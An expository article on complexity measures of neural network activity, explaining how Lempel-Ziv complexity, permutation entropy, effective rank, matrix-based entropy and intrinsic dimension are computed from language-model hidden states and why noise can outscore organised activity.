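# Complexity Measures of the Internal Activity of Neural Networks

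## What does complexity mean for a network's activity?

Complexity measures of neural activity quantify how varied a network's activity is, or how hard it is to compress. Neuroscientists compute them from brain recordings. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) summarises the pattern that made the measures popular: the complexity of the electroencephalogram (EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp) falls during deep sleep and under the anaesthetic propofol, and rises in psychedelic states. Researchers now compute the same measures, and related ones, from the internal activity of artificial neural networks, mostly large language models. They hope a high score will show when a model does something elaborate with its input.

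### From units to a table of numbers

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds one number at a time. The simplest design, the feed-forward network, has an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2026) describes each unit as typically connected to every unit of the next layer. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same, while the activations change with every input. The network's activity is the activations of all its units together.

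A language model works on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model, in the account of *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), is a machine that predicts the next one. To write a whole text it repeats a single step, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out: predict a token, append it to the text so far, predict again. (The technical word for this is "autoregressive".)

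Nearly all of the language models in this literature are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how every layer adds two contributions to this vector, one from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and one from a small feed-forward network. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

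A researcher can turn this into something like a brain recording by stacking the hidden states in a table. Ugail and Howard did this with GPT-2-medium, a small and now old model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state. They had it write 256 tokens after a prompt. At each token, they recorded the newest hidden state in four of the layers, keeping the same 32 randomly chosen units from each layer. The resulting table has 256 rows, one per time step, and 128 columns, each tracking one unit over time as a column in an EEG file tracks one electrode. They also standardized each column, as EEG researchers do, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

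The comparison with EEG has limits. EEG equipment typically takes 250 to 1,000 samples a second for minutes or hours, whereas the model yields one sample per token, a few hundred in all. The 128 columns are also only about half a per cent of the 24,576 hidden-state values that GPT-2-medium produces for each token, though Ugail and Howard report that their results held when they varied the layers and units.

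The rows can also be tokens or whole texts instead of time steps. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) write a layer's hidden states as a matrix of N rows by D dimensions, and what a score measures depends on what the rows are, even if its name stays the same. With one row per token, the score measures the variety within a single text. With one row per text (the average of its hidden states), it measures how differently the model represents the texts in a collection.

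### Rich and trivial processing

We could give a language model three different inputs: the word "hello" repeated five hundred times, five hundred words drawn at random from a dictionary, and the opening pages of a story that was not in its training data.

After a few repetitions of "hello" the continuation is obvious, and the model only has to copy. With the random words, nothing in the text so far helps to predict what comes next, so there is no useful computation to do. Processing that only recites, repeats or passes on noise is trivial. To predict the story's next sentence well, a model has to work out from the text itself who the characters are, what has happened to them and whom "she" refers to. This processing is rich, meaning that it builds new structure from the input.

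Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, built a test set around this distinction for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Their "boring" examples were multiplication tables and similar drills, software licences that the model had memorised in training, and shuffled words. Their "interesting" examples were recently published chapters from Project Gutenberg, which they assumed the model had not seen, and code from a private collection.

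The next-token loss, which training reduces, is an obvious candidate for telling the two sides apart. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives the next "hello" a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. If the tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can average a loss below the logarithm of 50,000, about 10.8. The loss is therefore low for repetition and high for noise, though neither needs much computation.

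An intermediate loss is not enough to identify rich processing. Suppose the story has an average loss of 3. A text that is random for a little over a quarter of its length and repeats "hello" for the rest has the same average. Herrmann and colleagues make this point about a smaller experiment, in which they trained two networks from scratch on four kinds of sequence. Two kinds came from a fixed stock of snippets or a fixed stock of generating rules, and the networks could memorise both. The third kind was random, and the fourth followed rules that were new each time, so a network had to infer them on the spot. The loss was lowest on the memorised material, highest on the random tokens and intermediate on the new rules. You could not tell from the intermediate value alone whether a network had learned an intricate structure or met a mixture of easy and random parts. In Llama, the loss did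 not separate the interesting texts from the boring ones at all.

The distinction between rich and trivial rests on intuition, and Herrmann and colleagues grant that "interestingness" is hard to define. Copying, for example, is hard to classify. When a long random passage occurs twice, a model must store the first copy to predict the second. This places a substantial demand on the hidden states, but few people would call it interesting. It also raises the PHi loss, Herrmann and colleagues' own measure of new information in the hidden states. The extreme cases are still clear enough to test a measure on, and a measure that fails on them is unlikely to be useful on harder ones.

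### Entropy and the shortest description

Information theory defines "varied" precisely in two ways. The first, Shannon entropy, is a property of a source of messages, described by a set of probabilities. It is the average number of bits per symbol that an ideal code needs for messages from that source. A coin that lands heads with probability p has entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit per toss for a fair coin, about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0 for a coin with two heads.

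The Kolmogorov complexity of an individual string is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of 10,000 ones in a row, whose complexity is tiny because a one-line loop prints them. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that quotes it in full, because there are too few short programs to cover most strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The choice of programming language hardly matters, because it changes the complexity by at most a constant that is the same for all strings.

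Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity agree on long strings from a random source. Ten thousand tosses of the nine-in-ten coin have a Kolmogorov complexity of roughly 4,700 bits, which is 10,000 times the entropy of one toss. But the two measures can differ greatly when applied to a single message. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out, a source that sends only one of two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, yet each message may be arbitrarily complex. A researcher with one table of activations, and no idea how probable other tables were, has only a single message, so Kolmogorov's definition looks like the natural one to use.

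No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, gives the proof, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose a program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity of at least m bits. The length of this longer program is fixed except for the number m, which takes only about log₂ m bits to write. For a large enough m, the program is therefore far shorter than m bits. But it prints a string that no program shorter than m bits can print, which is a contradiction.

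One can still approach the value from above by running all the candidate programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest that has printed the string so far. But nobody can tell how close that program's length is to the true value, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print the string.

In practice, researchers estimate Kolmogorov complexity with a file compressor. A compressed file together with the decompression program is a program that prints the original, so its length is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity. The bound is loose for data such as the digits of π, in which a compressor such as gzip finds no pattern although a short program generates them. Vitányi defends the practice by assuming that natural data contain few constructions like π and consist mostly of regularities that a good compressor can find. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated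 algorithmic probability prior* (2022) adds that whether this holds depends on what produced the data, and that standard compressors give poor estimates for systems with high computational capacity or with many pseudo-random patterns.

Artificial networks fit the assumption badly. A computer can regenerate a model's activity exactly from the weights, the input and the random seed used to pick tokens. The program that does this is very long, but its length stays fixed as the model generates more text. The true complexity of a long enough table of activations is therefore small relative to its size, even if the table looks disordered. It seems safer to treat a compression score for activations as a measure of the repetition that one particular algorithm can find in them. Neither definition measures richness, since fair coin tosses get the highest value under both.

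### Activity, function, weights and output

"The complexity of a neural network" can refer to several things besides the complexity of its activity. Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new phrases in a string, appears in work on most of them.

The best-known case is the complexity of the function that a network computes, its mapping from inputs to outputs. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Listing the outputs for all 128 possible inputs in a fixed order gives a string of 128 bits, and the Lempel-Ziv complexity of this string is the complexity of the function. When they drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times, simple functions dominated. They estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average of the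 roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions, even with the widest spread of random weights, which weakened the bias toward simplicity most. They argue that this bias helps explain why large networks perform well on new data.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, showed that the preference depends on the type of unit and is not general to all neural networks. They also used untrained networks, evaluated them on a regular grid of inputs and compressed the outputs. Networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero, computed simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With other units, such as sine functions, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or the weights larger.

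Neither study measures the complexity of the activity in the hidden layers, which can differ greatly from the complexity of the function the network computes. Setting the weights into any network's output unit to zero makes the output the same for every input. The function is then as simple as possible, but every hidden unit behaves exactly as before. A measure of the function also gives one score per network, while a measure of the activity gives a separate score for each text.

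Other work locates complexity in the weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for one class of networks, the smallest total size of weights a network needs to print a given string grows in proportion to the string's Kolmogorov complexity divided by its logarithm.

Compression can also measure the complexity of the text a model writes, which is separate from the complexity of its activity. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) runs gzip on text documents and divides the compressed size by the original size, and Teney and colleagues computed the Lempel-Ziv complexity of 100-token sequences from untrained versions of GPT-2. Scores for text and activity are easy to confuse because both come from a model generating text. A page of "hello" compresses to almost nothing whatever the model does internally, but the hidden states behind each "hello" can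 differ because each depends on its position and the text before it.

Researchers therefore have to measure whether the activity behind such a page is as monotonous as the page itself, and much the same goes for the random words and the story. Does rich processing score higher on these measures than trivial processing, including noise? How can researchers test this without an independent measure of how rich a model's processing is? And which features of an artificial network change the score for reasons unrelated to the richness of its processing?

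## How are the measures computed?

A complexity measure reduces a table of activations to a single number. Lempel-Ziv complexity and permutation entropy first turn the activations into symbols, and their values depend on the order of the symbols. Effective rank, participation ratio, matrix-based entropy and intrinsic dimension keep the activations as numbers. Each row of the table is then a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and the value describes the cloud of points.

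### From activations to bits

Lempel-Ziv complexity needs a string of symbols from a small alphabet, usually zeros and ones. Researchers get this string by giving each unit its own threshold and writing 1 when the activation reaches it and 0 otherwise. EEG researchers often use the median of the signal as the threshold because, as *Relationship between the Presence of the ApoE ε4 Allele and EEG Complexity* explains, outliers hardly affect it. The median also gives every unit about as many ones as zeros.

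This step, binarisation, discards the size of the activations. A unit that swings between −50 and 50 yields the same bits as one that swings between −0.05 and 0.05, provided they cross their medians at the same moments. The second unit's swings may be too small to affect anything else in the network, but they count equally toward the score.

The bits from a single EEG electrode already form a string, but with many units the researcher has to choose an order. Reading the table row by row lists the bits of all the units at the first time step, then at the second, and so on. Reading it column by column lists the whole history of one unit, then of the next. Either way, Ugail and Howard's table of 256 rows and 128 columns would become a string of 32,768 bits.

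### Counting phrases

In 1976, Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published a procedure for cutting a string into phrases. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) describes each phrase as the longest match with the text seen so far, extended by one new symbol. The next phrase starts right after it. The Lempel-Ziv complexity is the number of phrases.

Take the sixteen bits 0001101001000101. The first phrase is 0, because there is nothing to copy yet. The next two zeros match earlier text, since a copy may start at the first bit and run on into the bits it has just produced. The 1 after them breaks the match, so the second phrase is 001. The next bit, 1, has occurred before, but 10 has not, which makes 10 the third phrase. After that, 10 is available for copying and 100 is new, and then 100 is available and 1000 is new. The remaining bits are 101, which occurred earlier in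 the string. The string ends before anything new turns up, and the leftover piece counts as a phrase anyway. The full division is

0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101

and the complexity is six.

A string of sixteen zeros splits into two phrases, a single 0 and then a copy that repeats it to the end. The alternating string 0101010101010101 splits into three: 0, then 1, then a copy that repeats the pair to the end.

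Longer strings have more phrases, so researchers divide the count by n/log₂ n, which is roughly the number of phrases in a very long random string of n bits. For sixteen bits this is 16/4, or 4, so the normalised complexity is 1.5 for the first string, 0.5 for the string of zeros and 0.75 for the alternating string.

The order of the bits affects the result. Suppose the first string came from a table of four units at four time steps, read row by row, so that the rows are 0001, 1010, 0100 and 0101. Reading the same table column by column gives 0100001101001001, which divides into seven phrases, 0 · 1 · 00 · 001 · 101 · 0010 · 01. The normalised complexity is then 1.75, although the activity is the same. A study therefore has to state which order it uses and use that order throughout.

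### Scores above 1

*Individual stability of single-channel EEG measures over one year in healthy adults* describes the normalised score as lying between 0, for a completely regular signal, and 1, but this holds only in the limit of very long strings. The example above scored 1.5, and the sixteen zeros did not score 0.

Each phrase can be read as an instruction to copy an earlier passage and add a symbol. Pointing to a place in a string of n bits takes about log₂ n bits, so Erturk and colleagues multiply the number of phrases by log n to approximate the length of a description of the string. Dividing that length by n gives the normalised complexity again. In the example, the six instructions take about 24 bits, more than the 16 bits of the string itself. In a short string, the matches are too short for the instructions to save space, which raises the score. This bias shrinks as strings get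 longer. Ten thousand alternating bits still have three phrases, but their normalised complexity is only 0.004.

The bias fades slowly, however. Lempel and Ziv proved an upper bound on the number of phrases, and *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues, 2013) examines it in detail. For a string of a million bits, the bound is more than twice n/log₂ n, and it comes within about 11 per cent of n/log₂ n only when strings reach roughly 4 × 10⁵⁰ bits. Real strings usually have far fewer phrases than the bound allows, but n/log₂ n is not an upper limit at any length a researcher will meet.

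Estevez-Rams and colleagues also showed how to construct strings with very high scores. Their procedure goes through all strings of length one, then two, then three and so on, appending each one that would form a new phrase. The first sixteen bits are 0100110001010000, which has seven phrases, one more than the example. A short program can carry out this procedure, so the resulting strings have a low Kolmogorov complexity for their length. Yet random strings of up to a million bits had fewer phrases on average than these strings. The strings with the highest Lempel-Ziv scores at a given length are therefore orderly in a way that the phrase rule cannot detect.

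They proposed dividing by the phrase count of such a constructed string instead of by n/log₂ n, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. The example then scores 6/7, or 0.86, and the zeros score 2/7, or 0.29. It is unclear whether this is better in general. In their tests on strings of 100,000 symbols, the new normalisation came closer to the known correct value for a simple chaotic system, but the usual one generally did better for biased coin tosses.

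*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) adjusts the count itself by averaging the number of phrases in the string and in its reversal, which gives the measure more possible values. (The example has six phrases in either direction.) The paper also sets the complexity of a constant string to log₂ n, half of what two phrases would give, because describing such a string only requires stating its length.

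Even with these adjustments, scores from texts of very different lengths can't be compared safely. If one text is 100 tokens long and another is 1,000, the shorter one may get a higher normalised score just because it is shorter. Cutting both texts to the same length avoids this problem.

### The link to entropy rate

For long strings, the normalised complexity has a precise meaning in terms of the source's entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol for an observer who knows all the earlier ones. The entropy rate can differ from the entropy calculated from symbol frequencies. Erturk and colleagues give the example of a string that alternates between zeros and ones, which has low complexity even though the two symbols are equally common and the entropy is therefore 1 bit per symbol. The string's entropy rate is 0 because each symbol determines the next.

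Ziv proved that the normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity approaches the entropy rate as the string grows, provided that the source is stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if the probability of any pattern stays the same over time, and ergodic if a single long enough string contains every pattern with its true frequency. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theorem and both conditions.

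A rough argument explains this result. A source with entropy rate h produces about 2^(hL) likely strings of length L. After n symbols, there are about n earlier places where a match could start, so matches typically grow until 2^(hL) is about n, which gives them a length of (log₂ n)/h. A string of n symbols therefore contains about h × n/log₂ n phrases, and dividing by n/log₂ n leaves h. For 10,000 tosses, this predicts about 750 phrases of about 13 tosses each if the coin is fair, and about 350 phrases of about 28 tosses each if it lands heads nine times in ten, which gives an entropy rate of 0.47.

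The accuracy of the estimated entropy rate depends on the length of the string. *Lempel-Ziv complexity analysis of one dimensional cellular automata* (2015) gives an error of around 0.01 for strings of 10,000 symbols, and refers to simulations that showed good agreement from about 2,000 symbols. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues tested the estimate on simple artificial sources whose entropy rate they could calculate, varying each source's settings over their full range. With strings of 256 symbols, the estimates already followed the general shape of the true curve, and above 1,000 symbols the two were almost indistinguishable. But they had rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the agreement is only in shape. The unscaled estimates still had a bias, which shrank with length. These results support using the measure to rank strings of equal length more than they support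 using it to estimate the entropy rate of a short string.

A network's activity probably does not meet the conditions of the theorem. While a language model writes, each hidden state depends on the whole text so far, and the text keeps growing and changing its subject. Joining many units into one string also adds jumps between units, which a single stationary source would not produce. Without the theorem, the score is still a well-defined count of phrases, and comparing two recordings made in the same way is still meaningful. But a score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean that the activity carries 0.6 bits per symbol.

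### Phrase counts and compressed files

*Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics* describes the measure in a common way, as proportional to the size of the data file after compression. The comparison has a historical reason, as the 1976 parsing procedure laid the basis for the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithms, according to *A Survey on Complexity Measures of Pseudo-Random Sequences* (2024). Gzip belongs to the same family.

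The size of a gzip file is yet another quantity. Gzip stores everything needed to rebuild the data, and it saves space by using a second code that gives common items shorter labels. It looks for matches only in the preceding 32 kilobytes, so it misses repeats from further back that the 1976 rule would find. It also adds at least 18 bytes of header and checksum to every file. The sixteen-bit example fits into 2 bytes, so its compressed file is mostly overhead. The size also depends on whether the researcher stores each bit as a bit or as a typed character. A gzip ratio is an entropy estimate based on the length of an encoded string, and Estevez-Rams and colleagues warn against confusing such estimates with the normalised phrase count.

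Different phrase rules cause a similar confusion. In 1978 Ziv and Lempel published another rule, in which each phrase is the shortest piece that differs from all earlier phrases, so a phrase can no longer copy an earlier passage that straddles two phrases. Under this rule the sixteen zeros have six phrases and the strict alternation has seven, as many as the irregular example string. It is not always clear which rule a piece of software follows. The function lempel_ziv_complexity in the code notebook *Short study of the Lempel-Ziv complexity* returns seven for sixteen alternating bits, where the 1976 rule gives three. *Lempel-Ziv complexity reference* (Ruffini, 2017) uses LZW, a later variant that builds a dictionary, and defines several normalisations based on description length.

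Erturk and colleagues found that the 1976 rule is less sensitive to small changes in a string, which is a practical reason to prefer it. They sampled 200-bit strings so that every level of complexity was equally common, flipped one bit in each and recalculated the score. On a scale from 0 to 200, the score changed by an average of 35 points under the 1978 rule and 6.6 under the 1976 rule. With ordinary random strings, which are nearly all highly complex, both changes were small, at 3.0 and 2.5. In binarised activity, a tiny disturbance can flip the bit for any activation close to its threshold, so a measure whose score changes greatly when one bit of a regular string flips is a poor choice for such data.

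### Permutation entropy

Permutation entropy also turns a series of numbers into symbols, but it compares each value with its neighbours instead of with a fixed threshold. *Measures of Entropy and Complexity in altered states of consciousness* (Mateos, Guevara Erra and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which Bandt and Pompe invented. The researcher chooses a window length d, often between 3 and 7 for EEG, and slides the window along the series. Each window's symbol records only the order of its values. There are d! (1 × 2 × … × d) possible orders, so d = 3 gives six, such as "lowest, middle, highest" or "middle, highest, lowest".

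The researcher counts how often each order occurs, turns the counts into shares P₁, P₂ and so on, and calculates their entropy. Dividing by the largest possible value gives a score between 0 and 1:

permutation entropy = −(Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ) / log₂ d!

A steadily rising series has only one order and scores 0. The zigzag 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7 contains four windows of length three. Two have the order "lowest, highest, middle" and two have "middle, lowest, highest", so the entropy is 1 bit and the score is 1/log₂ 6, or 0.39. In the more irregular series 2, 5, 3, 8, 9, 6, 7, 1, five of the six orders occur, one of them twice, and the score is 0.87. A second setting, the delay, determines whether a window contains consecutive values or, say, every third one. Mateos and colleagues used consecutive values throughout.

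The measure needs no threshold, and slow drifts affect it less than they affect measures with a fixed threshold. However, it treats a difference of 0.001 between neighbouring values the same as a difference of 100. It also covers only one unit at a time. Researchers usually average it over units, but the average does not show whether the units' activity changes together.

Long windows require long recordings. At d = 6 there are 720 possible orders, but a recording of 256 time steps contains only 251 windows. Even if every window had a different order, the score could not exceed log₂ 251/log₂ 720, or 0.84. At d = 3, the same recording has 254 windows, which is plenty for six possible orders.

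One can combine the two approaches by treating each order as a symbol and applying the 1976 rule to the resulting string. Mateos and colleagues call this permutation Lempel-Ziv complexity and note that, under the conditions of Ziv's theorem, it approaches the entropy rate of the sequence of orders. The alphabet then has up to 720 symbols, and *Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches* (2013) cautions that the Lempel-Ziv count may be unsuitable when the sequence is short relative to its alphabet. In an extreme case from Aragón-Pérez and colleagues, the Lempel-Ziv estimate from 500,000 random draws among 28,256 equally likely symbols was only 55 to 80 per cent of the true entropy. For short binary strings, the estimate is instead too high.

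### Counting directions

The remaining measures start from the cloud of points. If all the units rise and fall together, the points lie along a line, however many units there are. If the units vary independently and equally strongly, the cloud extends in every direction. Measures of effective dimensionality quantify where a cloud falls between these two cases. Del Giudice (2020) defines effective dimensionality as the number of independent dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the observed variables.

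The calculation uses the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variance along the cloud's main axes, which are perpendicular to each other. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Two measures then follow:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

participation ratio = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ² = 1 / Σ pₖ²

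Suppose the variance is split among four directions in shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy of the shares is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, so the effective rank is 2 to the power 1.75, or 3.36. The squares of the shares add up to 0.34375, so the participation ratio is 1 / 0.34375, or 2.91. Both measures would be 4 if the four shares were equal, and 1 if all the variance were in one direction.

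The participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank, because squaring shrinks small shares the most. For example, if one direction holds half the variance and a thousand others divide the rest equally, the participation ratio is just under 4 and the effective rank is about 63. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the many weak directions carry something that matters or only small random fluctuations, and we cannot tell which from the two numbers alone.

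*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced the effective rank as a continuous version of the ordinary rank of a matrix. The ordinary rank counts every direction that has any variance. One of the paper's examples amounts to four variables in a ring, each with correlation ρ to its two neighbours and ρ² to the variable opposite. The ordinary rank is 4 for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1. The effective rank is 4 when ρ is 0, about 3.1 when ρ is 0.5 and about 1.5 when ρ is 0.9.

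Their definition uses singular values, which has led to two versions with the same name. One uses the singular values of the covariance matrix, which are its eigenvalues, so the formula above applies. The other uses the singular values of the table of activations itself. Once each column has a mean of zero, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The square roots are more even than the eigenvalues, so the result is higher (3.83 instead of 3.36 in the example). *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which studies how further training changes a web-browsing agent, uses the covariance version for hidden states and also reports the participation ratio.

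Rotating the cloud changes neither measure, but it can change a Lempel-Ziv score, which depends on the axes along which the researcher applies the thresholds. Rescaling individual units does change both measures, so it matters whether the researcher has standardised the columns. The number of rows also limits the scores, because N points, once centred on their mean, vary in at most N − 1 directions. A twenty-token prompt therefore has an effective rank of at most 19, even in a model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Longer texts can score higher, so the texts being compared should again have the same length.

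### Matrix-based entropy

Matrix-based entropy, the measure around which Skean and colleagues organise their comparison of layers, starts from a similarity matrix instead. If Z is the matrix with one hidden state per row, then K = ZZᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of rows, calculated by multiplying the two rows number by number and adding up the products. With p₁, p₂ and so on now standing for the eigenvalues of K divided by their sum, the entropy of order α is

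S_α = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σ pₖ^α

The formula is undefined at α = 1, but as α approaches 1 it approaches the ordinary entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Skean and colleagues mostly use this limit. At α = 2 the formula equals −log Σ pₖ². For the shares in the example, the two values are 1.75 bits and 1.54 bits, the base-2 logarithms of 3.36 and 2.91.

ZZᵀ and ZᵀZ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and if every column of Z has a mean of zero, ZᵀZ is the covariance matrix multiplied by a constant. In that case, matrix-based entropy of order 1 is the logarithm of the effective rank, and matrix-based entropy of order 2 is the logarithm of the participation ratio. A study that reports "entropy" and another that reports "effective rank" may therefore have measured the same property on different scales.

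The equivalence depends on subtracting the mean, which the definition does not require. Suppose that all the hidden states in the example share a large constant component, orthogonal to the directions in which they vary, and that it accounts for 90 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues. The shares become 0.9, 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.0125, and the entropy drops from 1.75 bits to 0.64, even though the differences between the hidden states are unchanged. A low matrix-based entropy can therefore mean either that the states vary in few directions or only that they share a large constant component.

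### Intrinsic dimension

All measures based on eigenvalues count straight directions, so they overestimate the dimension of a curved shape. Points spread evenly around a circle have two equal eigenvalues and an effective rank of 2, although a single number, the angle, locates each point. The discrepancy can be much larger. A curve whose coordinates are the cosine and sine of t, of 2t, and so on up to 10t has equal variance in each of its twenty dimensions, so its effective rank is 20, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because t alone locates each point.

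Estimators of intrinsic dimension avoid the problem by using only small neighbourhoods, where a smooth curve or surface is nearly flat. They rely on how volume grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a ball around a point doubles the length of a line inside the ball, quadruples the area of a surface and multiplies a d-dimensional volume by 2ᵈ.

For each point, let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second nearest neighbours, and let μ be the ratio r₂/r₁. If the points are spread evenly within a d-dimensional neighbourhood, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The ratio μ exceeds a value x ≥ 1 when the nearest neighbour lies inside a smaller ball of radius r₂/x. This smaller ball takes up x⁻ᵈ of the volume, so the chance that μ exceeds x is x⁻ᵈ. The median ratio should therefore be 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface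 and 1.07 in ten dimensions, so the two neighbours are nearly the same distance away when d is large.

An estimator finds the dimension that makes the observed ratios most likely. For first and second neighbours, this is d = 1 divided by the average of ln μ. For example, an average of 0.1 gives an intrinsic dimension of 10.

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, apply a more general version called GRIDE, which can compare more distant neighbours, to the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt. They chose the second and fourth nearest neighbours after checking how the estimate changed with the choice, because the closest neighbours can reflect small random fluctuations and distant ones can lie around a bend in the surface.

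The even-spread assumption has to hold only locally. In a separate test, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the density around a token stayed roughly constant out to about its twentieth neighbour. They also tried two other estimators. One uses all the distances within a neighbourhood, and the other uses the angles between lines drawn from the neighbourhood's centre to its points, which are typically close to right angles in high dimensions. All three estimators gave qualitatively similar results.

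This method is also less reliable on short texts. Viswanathan and colleagues considered about 500 tokens the minimum for a reliable estimate and used 1,024 from every prompt. Estimation is harder in high dimensions because the ratios cluster near 1. The median is 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.04 in twenty, so small errors in the distances cause large errors in the estimated dimension. Identical hidden states need separate treatment because a nearest neighbour at distance zero gives no usable ratio.

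### The measures compared

The table assumes recordings of equal length and the most common version of each measure. Shuffling the rows of a recording does not change its score on the last four measures, so they cannot reflect the order of events in a text.

| Measure | What it takes in | What it ignores | What makes it rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | One string of bits, from thresholding each unit and putting the bits in a fixed order | The size of the activations; regularities other than exact repeats | Fewer and shorter repeats of earlier stretches |
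| Permutation entropy | The order of values in short windows of one unit's activity | The size of the differences; relations between units | More equal use of all the possible orders |
| Effective rank | Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix | The order of the rows; curvature; overall scale | A more even spread of variance, with weak directions adding noticeably |
| Participation ratio | The same eigenvalues | The same, and to a large extent weak directions | A more even spread of variance among the strongest directions |
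| Matrix-based entropy | Eigenvalues of the similarity matrix of hidden states | The order of the rows; curvature; overall scale | Hidden states that have less in common and vary in more directions |
| Intrinsic dimension | Distances from each hidden state to its nearest neighbours | The order of the rows; large-scale shape; overall scale | More independent directions of variation within small neighbourhoods |

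## Why can noise score higher than organised activity?

Normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity tracks the entropy rate in long strings. No source of bits has a higher entropy rate than a fair coin, so a long recording of pure noise scores close to the maximum. Estevez-Rams and colleagues constructed strings that score slightly higher than noise, but these are unlikely to turn up in a recording. *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity* states the general rule that any pattern or correlation makes a sequence less complex than a random one.

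As an example, we can compare three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is all zeros. The second repeats a 0, a 1 and the result of a fair coin toss, an example used in *Beyond Kolmogorov and Shannon* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai, 2022). The third consists only of coin tosses. One bit in three is random in the second string, so its entropy rate is a third of a bit per symbol. The rough formula h × n/log₂ n gives about 250 phrases for the second string and about 750 for the third, while the string of zeros has two. The normalised scores are close to 0 for the zeros, 0.33 for the pattern and 1 for the coin tosses.

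The patterned string gets a middling score only because a third of its bits are random. If the coin also decided the second bit of each triple, there would be less of a pattern and the score would rise to about 0.67. If the third bit were always 0, the pattern would be complete and the score would drop to almost 0.

A system can score high without any randomness. The logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with ax(1 − x), is deterministic but becomes chaotic for some values of a. *Dynamical Complexity Of Short and Noisy Time Series* (2016) compared the map's Lempel-Ziv complexity with its Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast two nearly identical starting values drift apart. For values of a from 3.55 to 4, the correlation between the two measures was 0.89.

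Noise can also score higher than organised activity on the other measures. Independent noise of equal strength in every unit spreads the variance evenly over all directions, which maximises effective rank. In a long recording, it also produces every order of neighbouring values equally often, which maximises permutation entropy. Several researchers have proposed measures that are low for both order and noise, and high only for activity in between.

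### Sophistication

One can describe a string in two parts, first specifying a set of strings that share a pattern and then picking out one member. For a million bits of the 0-1-coin pattern, the set contains every string with the fixed zeros and ones in the right places, and a program of a few lines can list them. Picking out the right member takes about 333,000 bits, one for each toss. Kolmogorov complexity includes both parts, so here almost all of it comes from the coin tosses.

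Sophistication includes only the part that specifies the set. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, trace the idea to Kolmogorov and give Koppel's definition. Let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the string x, and K(S) the length of the shortest program that lists all members of a set S and then halts. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) among the sets that contain x and satisfy

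K(S) + log₂ |S| ≤ K(x) + c

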